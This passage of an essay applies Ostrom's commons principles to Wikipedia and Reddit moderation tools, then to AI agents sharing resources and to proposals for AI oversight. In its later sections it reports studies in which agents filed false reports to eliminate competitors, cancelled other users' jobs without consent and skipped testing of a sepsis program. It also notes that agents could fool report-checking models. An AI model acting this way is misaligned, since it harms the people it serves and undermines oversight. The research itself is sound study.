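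Unlike groundwater, Wikipedia's text doesn't run out with use. Linåker and Runeson (2022), in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, argue that the scarce resource in such projects is the labour and computing needed to maintain them. A vandal uses up volunteers' time much as a farmer uses up groundwater. But volunteers can leave more easily than a farmer can move a farm, so Wikipedia has to attract people as well as restrain them. Champion and Hill (2025), in *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods*, found that more experienced contributors, including those without an account, tend to work on articles whose quality lags behind their popularity. If enforcement drives beginners away, the site loses some of the people who would later have done this work.

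### How Wikipedia checks an edit

Wikipedia's members write its rules and enforce them in steps that resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions. The first response to a bad edit is usually a revert. Volunteers then leave warnings, which become sterner if the person continues, and an administrator, also a volunteer, can block the account for a day or indefinitely.

ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers built, reverts the most obvious vandalism without human approval. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that the program rejected more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within 5 seconds.

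For less obvious cases, a classifier called ORES estimated the probability that each edit was damaging. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) describes how this worked in 2019 and early 2020. ORES was trained partly on edits that volunteers had labelled without seeing who made them. Edits that scored above certain thresholds got a coloured dot in the list of recent changes, meaning "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging". Volunteers who had switched the feature on could then decide whether to revert the edit.

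Because most edits are harmless, a low threshold for flagging them produces many false positives. The same would be true for an association checking pumping quotas. Volunteers took no action on more than four in five of the edits that scored just above the lowest threshold. The dots marking flagged edits still saved volunteers from reading all the others, and a mistaken dot did not harm an innocent editor if the volunteer checked the edit carefully.

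### Newcomers who did not come back

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues suspected that quality control was driving newcomers away. They sampled 100 new accounts from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and volunteers judged each person's first edits without seeing the dates. From 2006 onwards, about 80 per cent of newcomers were at least trying to help, so an influx of vandals could not explain the decline.

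But the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent.

The extra reverts can directly explain only a small part of that fall. Even if all of the additional 12 per cent of newcomers who had an edit reverted gave up as a result, the share who stayed would fall by about 3 percentage points, because only about a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed. The actual fall was 14 points. Deleted articles, later reverts and a colder reception could account for some of the rest. The samples are small, with about 80 well-meaning newcomers in each half-year.

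Halfaker and colleagues also estimated that a well-meaning newcomer with a 25 per cent chance of staying would have a 17 per cent chance after a manual revert and only 2 per cent after a revert made with a bot or other software tool, though the second figure could be anywhere from below 1 to about 16 per cent. The estimate for all newcomers, including vandals, is much more precise, and a revert made with a tool halved their odds of staying compared with a manual one. But volunteers may use the tools more often on people who never meant to stay.

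The researchers have clearer evidence on how conversation changed. By custom, a Wikipedia editor whose edit is reverted raises the disagreement on the article's discussion page. The researchers checked whether the more experienced editor replied within a week when a newcomer did this.

| How the experienced editor made the revert | Replied to the newcomer |
|---|---|
| By hand (2010) | 56% |
| With Twinkle, which adds buttons to the normal web page | 53% |
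| With Rollback, a one-click revert | about 30% |
| With Huggle, a separate program for reviewing edits quickly | 7% |

Although 918 newcomers tried to discuss a revert with one of the major bots, the bots never replied because nobody had programmed them to. Twinkle and Huggle users both had software to help them, so automation as such does not explain the difference between their reply rates of 53 and 7 per cent. Huggle presents suspect edits one after another for quick decisions, and its users may also have dealt with more real vandals. They still judged edits but had largely stopped explaining their decisions. Ostrom saw a light first penalty as a sign of trust, which a revert without any answer can hardly convey.

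Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) repeats most of this analysis on 769 other large wikis. On average, they also grew and then declined, newcomers' edits were reverted more often as the wikis aged, and fewer newcomers stayed. These wikis had too few bots to estimate the effect of automated tools. But if communities with hardly any bots went through the same cycle, automation cannot be its main cause, though it may have made Wikipedia's decline worse.

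### What a flag changes

Volunteers have long used shortcuts to decide which edits to check, such as whether the editor has an account. Many vandals don't have one, but neither do many people who make good edits, such as correcting a date. TeBlunthuis and colleagues asked whether flags from a classifier made volunteers rely less on this shortcut.

The thresholds for marking an edit with a dot are arbitrary, and edits that score just above and just below one are almost equally likely to be damaging. If the threshold is 0.60, for example, an edit that scores 0.61 gets a dot and one that scores 0.59 doesn't. If volunteers revert the first much more often, the dot is probably the reason. A study of 23 Wikipedia language editions made this comparison, using only edits within 0.03 of a threshold and counting reverts by other people within 48 hours. At the lowest threshold, a dot raised the chance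 of a revert from about 6 to about 17 per cent. The table shows how this differed between groups.

| Flag | Editor | Chance of a revert without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Account, no profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
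| Maybe damaging | Account and profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, volunteers were more than twice as likely to revert an edit by someone without an account as an equally suspect edit by someone with one. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the flag cut this gap from 18 percentage points to about 6. Flagging increased reverts for both groups, but especially for editors with accounts, whose bad edits volunteers had tended to overlook. The classifier was biased against people without accounts, so their edits were probably less damaging than their scores implied, which makes the gap among unflagged edits look even less fair.

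Among editors with accounts, the lowest flag widened the gap between those with and without a profile page from less than 2 points to almost 11. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteers may not have been especially suspicious of editors without a page to begin with, so the classifier's own bias against them had more effect. Because a detector can reduce one prejudice while strengthening another, an association that wants fairer enforcement would have to check how its flags affect each group.

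More reverts are an improvement only if they remove the right edits. The researchers measured the share of reverts that a third person undid, since undoing a revert suggests it was a mistake. For edits by people without accounts, a "likely damaging" flag reduced this share from 3.08 to 2.81 per cent. This small improvement may overstate the accuracy of the reverts, because the third person could see the same flag and might have trusted it too.

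The thresholds also create unfairness, because two people who make nearly identical edits can have very different chances of being reverted if one edit scores a hundredth of a point higher. TeBlunthuis and colleagues prefer Huggle's approach of sorting edits by score so that volunteers start with the worst, though Huggle's users rarely replied to newcomers. The study compares edits with and without a flag, so it can't show whether total reverts rose after the tool arrived. The researchers tried to find out, but the number of reverts varied too much over time to tell.

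### AutoModerator on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site made up of more than 100,000 communities, each with its own rules. Volunteer moderators write and enforce these rules, and Reddit's employees enforce a few site-wide ones. Members can report posts and vote them up or down, but they normally don't elect the moderators, so these communities fit Ostrom's principles less well than Wikipedia does.

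AutoModerator is a program that removes or flags posts containing text patterns that a community's moderators have specified. For example, a cooking community that forbids advertising could have it remove posts that link to certain shops. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others about the program. They found that moderators relied on it heavily. According to MIT Technology Review's report on the study, *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), the program saved moderators time and could spare them some of the strain of reading offensive posts.

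Automated moderation also made work for moderators. According to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), they have to keep updating the program's patterns as people change their behaviour and language, and they exchange many messages with users it has wrongly banned. A pattern that catches an insult will also catch a post by someone describing how a stranger insulted them. Venkatagiri's summary of the study, *The Case of Reddit Automoderator* (2020), adds that moderators needed better ways to check how well their patterns performed.

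*Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* covers 156 Reddit communities and finds that volunteer moderators policed 20.9 per cent more after their community adopted bots, particularly under subjective rules, such as a requirement to be civil. In larger communities they also gave more explanations and suggestions, and moderators were more likely to stay on. An earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Machine-powered Platform Governance*, found the increase mainly in communities with many users and detailed guidelines.

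Moderators' work therefore both grew and changed. The bots handled more of the clear-cut cases, and people spent more time on those that needed judgement. Huggle, by contrast, left the judging to people but discouraged them from talking. Part of the increase in moderators' work may have other causes, since communities choose when to adopt a bot and may do so when they expect more trouble.

The result also seems to conflict with the trial in Peru, where villagers offered less to community patrols once paid monitors had taken over. But ordinary residents pulled back in Peru, whereas the Reddit study counted the work of moderators. We would need data on members' reports to know whether members became less vigilant after the bots arrived. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) explains that members' reports go into the same queue as AutoModerator's flags for moderators to review, so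 a bot can add to those reports without replacing them.

### Language models that apply the rules

In August 2026, Reddit announced wider use of Rules Hub, a tool that uses a large language model to check whether a post breaks a rule written in ordinary English. More than 700 communities had tested it. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that the tool is optional, and that moderators decide whether it flags a suspected breach for review or removes the post automatically. According to Social Media Today, they can also preview the results before turning it on and read logs of its actions. Moderators needed to check AutoModerator's work too, and these features meet some of that need.

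The main change since the older studies is that machines can enforce more kinds of rules. AutoModerator matches words, so the moderators of the 156 communities could leave it the simple rules and concentrate on the subjective ones. A language model can also apply subjective rules, such as those about civility or staying on topic. If moderators let it remove posts on its own, they may do less work, and the 20.9 per cent increase would be a poor guide to what happens next. If they use it only to flag posts, their position will be closer to that of Wikipedia's volunteers, who followed the flags quite often but still made each decision.

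Moderators had not yet handed over much of this work. In *Reddit mods*, Scott quotes one who said that Rules Hub could enforce only 2 of their community's 8 rules, and a Reddit vice-president who admitted that the tool was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. These are reactions to a new product, not measurements of its accuracy. In *Collective Intelligence Online*, Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) think that existing tools support moderators poorly, and propose a framework for designing AI products that add to human judgement.

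### Who keeps control of the rules

Enforcers can lose authority even while they are as busy as ever. On Wikipedia, ordinary members lost some of their say over the rules. Halfaker and colleagues found that the community accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies or guidelines in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and that by 2011 people made only 16 proposals a year. Newer editors' changes to existing policies were also more likely to be reverted. The same thing happened to newer editors on the 769 wikis with few bots, so software is probably not the cause. The cause may instead be that longtime members become attached to the rules they wrote.

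The volunteers who policed Wikipedia had more control over their tools. They supplied labels for training the classifier, and its operators adjusted the thresholds partly in response to community feedback. Minecraft administrators choose their own enforcement programs too, though their players may have little say. Frey and Sumner found that large, successful servers relied more on rules that concentrate power in the administrator.

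On Reddit, the company has more of the control. Reddit says in one of its safety reports that moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments in a single reporting period. Automated systems, including AutoModerator, handled 68.6 per cent of these removals, and people handled the other 25 million or so. The automated removals followed settings that moderators had chosen, so the percentage alone does not mean moderators had lost control. But the company wants Rules Hub and related tools to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement functions. It also plans to move outside developers' programs onto its own platform, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). It has promised not to change the current arrangements until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

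Under Rules Hub, moderators would still write the rules and choose the penalties, but Reddit would supply the program that interprets the rules. A moderator can read an AutoModerator pattern, see why it removed a post and correct the pattern. With a language model, a rule could start to catch different posts because Reddit had updated the model, even though the community had not changed the rule.

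## AI agents that share resources and proposals for AI oversight

Reddit's Rules Hub uses a language model to check what people post. Companies now also build language models into AI agents, which carry out tasks largely on their own by running code, sending messages or making bookings, so people have to check what the models do. Several agents working for different people may draw on one computing budget, much as farmers draw on one aquifer.

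When software monitors people, Ostrom's fourth principle applies as she wrote it, so whoever runs the software should be one of those people or answer to them. When AI agents use the resource, the monitor should answer to the people the agents work for, not to the agents as a literal reading would suggest. Those people lose when the budget runs out, so they are the better counterpart to the irrigators. A company that checks its own agents is monitoring its own use of the resource, like a farmer who reads his own meter.

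### A lake with five language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation that most later work starts from. In it, five agents run by the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch, and then the agents see and discuss all the catches. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the lake refills to only 80 tons, then to 40, and the agents empty it in the third month.

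The researchers ran this game and two similar ones, about a pasture and a polluted river, with 15 models. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, and most models never did. Conversation reduced overuse by 21 per cent. When a greedy newcomer joined a group with settled habits, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33 per cent. A 2025 replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results.

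All of these models are now obsolete. The agents in GovSim could talk to one another but not punish one another, and they didn't need a monitor because the game showed everyone's catch.

### Agents that punish, report and legislate

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let agents inspect one another, pay to punish, and vote each round on a shared catch limit. The agents had to work out how their catches affected the lake. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from successful neighbours lasted 16 rounds on average, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Cooperation collapsed faster after the researchers switched punishment off, but the agents in that test followed fixed formulas, so the result doesn't show whether punishment improves the behaviour of language models.

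In *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026), one greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds despite social pressure from the other agents. The researchers then added a rule under which a majority vote immediately returned an agent's catch to the lake. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight runs per condition. Returning the fish protects the lake even if the greedy agent is indifferent to punishment. The rule resembles the water repayments in La Mancha Oriental.

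Voting works only if the accusations are true. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated a fishery, a group of marketing agents competing for attention on social media, and a group of competing chatbots. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and at first any report removed the accused. The researchers made half the agents bad, either by training them on harmful advice and insecure code or by telling them to win at all costs.

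The badly trained marketing agents and chatbots filed false reports to get rid of competitors, although their training did not involve reporting. In the fishery, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt argue that a fisher loses when others overfish, so it gains by reporting those who do. Ostrom gives a similar explanation for why irrigators watch the neighbour whose turn comes before theirs. But fishing agents told to win at all costs accused others indiscriminately, and their reports removed most of the fishers within three rounds.

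The researchers then compared ways of handling reports. In the table, a score of 1 means a method was no better than chance at removing rule-breakers rather than rule-keepers.

| What happens after a report | Marketing, bad training | Chatbots, bad training | Fishery, bad training | Fishery, told to win at all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accused is out | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.81 |
| A small language model checks first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
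| As above, and false accusers are out | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 1.62 |
| Reports count by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| As above, with rising penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.91 |

Removing false accusers backfired among the badly trained chatbots, because honest agents also make mistakes. The last method was the most dependable and came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. It gives each agent a reputation:

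(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker confirmed, f is the number it rejected, and k sets how heavily a false report counts. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3, just enough for its report to trigger a check. If k is 3, one false report cuts its reputation to 1/3, so its next accusation triggers a check only if another report adds to it. A second false report cuts it to 1/6. These graduated sanctions apply to those who make reports, and an irrigators' association that relies on complaints from neighbours could use the same idea.

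In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) also let the agents make the rules. Five agents wrote laws for their lake as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved them. When there was enough fish for everyone, the share of communities that survived without any member starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent (21 to 30 of 40 runs), but this gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

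When the lake could not feed all five agents, laws hardly helped. Chen and Szolnoki similarly found that compliance cannot save a resource that grows too slowly. The agents often drafted laws to expel members, then voted against those laws. A starting reserve of 100 units, which the agents could pass laws to share out, raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent.

### Teams in which nobody is responsible

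In these simulations the agents know that they share a resource and have to protect it, but agents at work may just do the task they are given. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave between 4 and 16 researchers a shared overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Either one agent served all the researchers or each researcher had their own agent. The table shows how much of the best possible value two of Anthropic's Claude models achieved.

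| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse partly because a smaller share of their agents did anything. Among the Sonnet 5 agents that could send messages, 66 per cent acted at all in teams of four and 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen instead cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

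The researchers then added a team leader with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams. Every version helped, including one in which the leader could only give advice. Teams of four and eight beat the single agent when their leader was told to rank jobs by value.

But a leader isn't always necessary. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine ones. Standing instructions, such as never to offer an urgent patient just a place on a waiting list, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The single agent reached 84.3 per cent without those instructions.

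Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied safety rather than scarcity. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95 per cent meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

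A single agent and a team of a manager and eight programmers each had to choose between the goals. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With the other four Claude models, the gap ranged from 1 to 36 points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

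Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the instructions told them to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped with most models. A safety specification written by the manager helped less, and seemed to make the agents more cautious without making them test more. Only combining the two worked reliably, and even that left a gap of 8 points with one model on a second task, which was to recommend news without spreading misinformation.

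In Ostrom's terms, checking the whole program is like a night patrol that each member would rather leave to someone else, and naming a safety lead is like hiring a guard. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so it is still unknown whether naming a safety lead works for other companies' agents.

### Why the agents are poor stand-ins for villagers

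*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with the people in a well-known experiment, and the results suggest that simulations of models sharing a lake are not a reliable substitute for experiments on human communities. In each round, seven agents chose whether to join a group that could punish and reward its members, then decided how much of 20 tokens to put into a common project. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people.

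The totals were similar, but the behaviour behind them differed. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model handed out more than 0.88, and Llama almost never punished. Studying only the contributions would make the model seem a good substitute for people and give the wrong idea of how sanctions work. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed only 5.4 tokens.

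The agents' choices can also depend heavily on a few words. Rehm had agents vote on the same law, which would expel them from a lake that could not feed everyone. When the law came with a sentence about duty to the community, 91 per cent voted for their own removal, compared with 2.5 per cent when the sentence was about self-interest. Framing affects people too, but one sentence is unlikely to change a farmer's willingness to give up the farm that much.

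Language models' training data also covers the tragedy of the commons, and probably Ostrom's answer to it. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs from their agents partly because models may repeat strategies they learned in training. Results also go out of date quickly. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas that they face only once. Agents also have no livelihood at stake and no relatives among the other users. So these simulations are useful for finding loopholes in rules, such as an incentive to file false reports, and for designing rules for agents, but they provide little evidence about whether a village would accept those rules.

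### Applying Ostrom's principles to AI

Other research examines whether existing human institutions would suit AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) divides what goes into AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests of models), and energy. Its taxonomy classifies institutions by layer and by which of Ostrom's eight principles they put into practice. Examples include a cooperative whose members own and manage their pooled data, and a group that trains an openly licensed model on a public supercomputer.

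Computing power fits Ostrom's definition easily, since two groups cannot use the same chip at the same time. With data, as with Wikipedia's text, the scarce resource is the work of maintaining it. Monitoring in this scheme means being able to audit where data came from, how a model behaves and how much energy it uses.

Garrido-Merchán acknowledges obstacles, including free-riding and "openwashing", in which a company presents a system as open while withholding important parts. The hardest obstacle may be that few organisations can afford the computing power to train the largest models. Ostrom's irrigators already had wells when they organised, but a data cooperative without computing power may have to ask the companies it wants to restrain to run its models.

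Zhou and Ianchenko's paper on the Linux kernel does not deal with AI, but it offers a better analogy for harm done by agents. They study shared burdens that a community tries to reduce, such as electronic waste and faulty code, and find that institutions that handle these well tend to follow Ostrom's principles, especially clear boundaries and nested organisation. Mistakes by AI agents resemble faulty code more than overfishing, because each agent adds to a problem that others have to clean up. But the evidence comes from only two cases, and people do the work in both.

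Several of the principles are harder to apply to agents than to people, partly because anyone can copy an agent. Under Ye and Steinhardt's formula, an agent with one false report has a reputation of 1/3, and a newly registered copy has 2/3. The owner would do better to delete the agent and register a copy, unless registration is costly or the record is tied to the owner.

The Linux kernel's maintainers faced a similar problem in 2021, when researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted faulty code. The maintainers banned everyone with an email address from the university and decided to reverse its earlier contributions. Penalising the organisation behind an agent would likewise punish people who had done nothing wrong.

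Copies may also make the same mistakes. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine identical agents chose where to send their requests and could complete up to eight jobs. In two models, groups completed about 7.25 jobs when each agent saw a different number and fewer than 6 when all nine saw the same one, although total requests for the main resource hardly changed. Agents that saw the same number apparently tended to make the same choice. So a verdict shared by nine copies is much less reassuring than one shared by nine neighbours, and counting the copies' votes separately gives their owner nine votes.

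Fines are a second difficulty because the deterrence model assumes that an offender wants to avoid the penalty. An agent has no money of its own, and its response to a threat depends on its training and instructions, so the company or person who runs it has to pay the fine. Rules that return what the agent took, or block its access, work even if the agent does not respond to threats, but they cannot undo every kind of damage.

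A village can start with a warning because the offender usually needs days to repeat the offense. If someone takes an hour to read the first flag on an agent that makes ten requests a second, the agent will have made 36,000 requests in that time. The first penalty for agents therefore has to be automatic and easy to reverse, such as a temporary limit on requests, with people deciding on anything heavier. Another option is to prevent violations, as kernel maintainers do by reviewing code before it enters the system. One of Paliskara and colleagues' remedies forced agents to read one another's messages before committing to a decision.

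### Oversight that people would accept

Six choices largely determine whether people have reason to trust an oversight system, whether it monitors them or AI agents.

According to Garrido-Merchán, a commons differs most sharply from a firm or a regulator in that the people affected can change the rules. An association would vote on what its cameras record and when its software raises a flag, and people who share a computing budget would set limits for their agents. This is much harder for a model with millions of users, because they have no clear boundary as a group, most would never vote, and a small organised minority could decide for everyone. It is more realistic to let each community decide how it uses a model and leave rules about the model itself to larger bodies.

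One proposal, which Garrido-Merchán credits to Delacroix and Lawrence, is a data trust, in which a trustee controls pooled data and must act in the interests of the people the data describes. But a trustee can only protect or examine the data it receives, and the company that runs an AI agent usually produces the records of what the agent did.

Evaluators now working inside AI companies can see far more than outsiders, but they depend on the companies they monitor for their access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four work within an agreed scope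 and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Ye and Steinhardt's results support having a report trigger a check rather than a penalty. For people, the check can be a phone call, as in La Mancha Oriental, and the surveillance experiments suggest that people resist less when software is used to give them feedback than when it is used to judge them. With fast AI agents, waiting for a check may allow serious damage, but pausing every accused agent would let agents stop their competitors by accusing them. Weighing reports by the reporter's record reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. Ye and Steinhardt also warn that a sophisticated agent could learn to fool the language model that checks reports.

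Farmers can elect fellow irrigators to a jury. For a team of agents, Srinivasan and colleagues give the equivalent role to a safety lead with authority over the whole project. In their experiments, the lead ran on the same model as the agents it supervised, so it could share their blind spots, and no other agent was clearly responsible for stepping in if it failed. A human judge would avoid the shared blind spots, but could do the job only if there were few enough cases for a person to read.

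Garrido-Merchán keeps Ostrom's requirement for quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes. Wikipedia's major bots did not meet it, because they never replied to newcomers who questioned a revert. But free appeals are easy to abuse, and an agent willing to file false reports could file thousands of appeals. Requiring that the person or company behind the agent file any appeal, perhaps with a deposit, would limit this. People flagged by software should not have to pay, since many may have broken no rule.

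For AI, Garrido-Merchán interprets Ostrom's seventh principle as legal recognition of bodies such as data trusts and cooperatives. These bodies would need that recognition to refuse a company access or enforce a penalty against it. An authority strong enough to enforce a community's decisions can also take over making them, as the Júcar river authority could once every well sends it readings. A law could reduce that risk by giving the community the right to hear a case first and requiring the authority to explain publicly why it overruled the community's decision.
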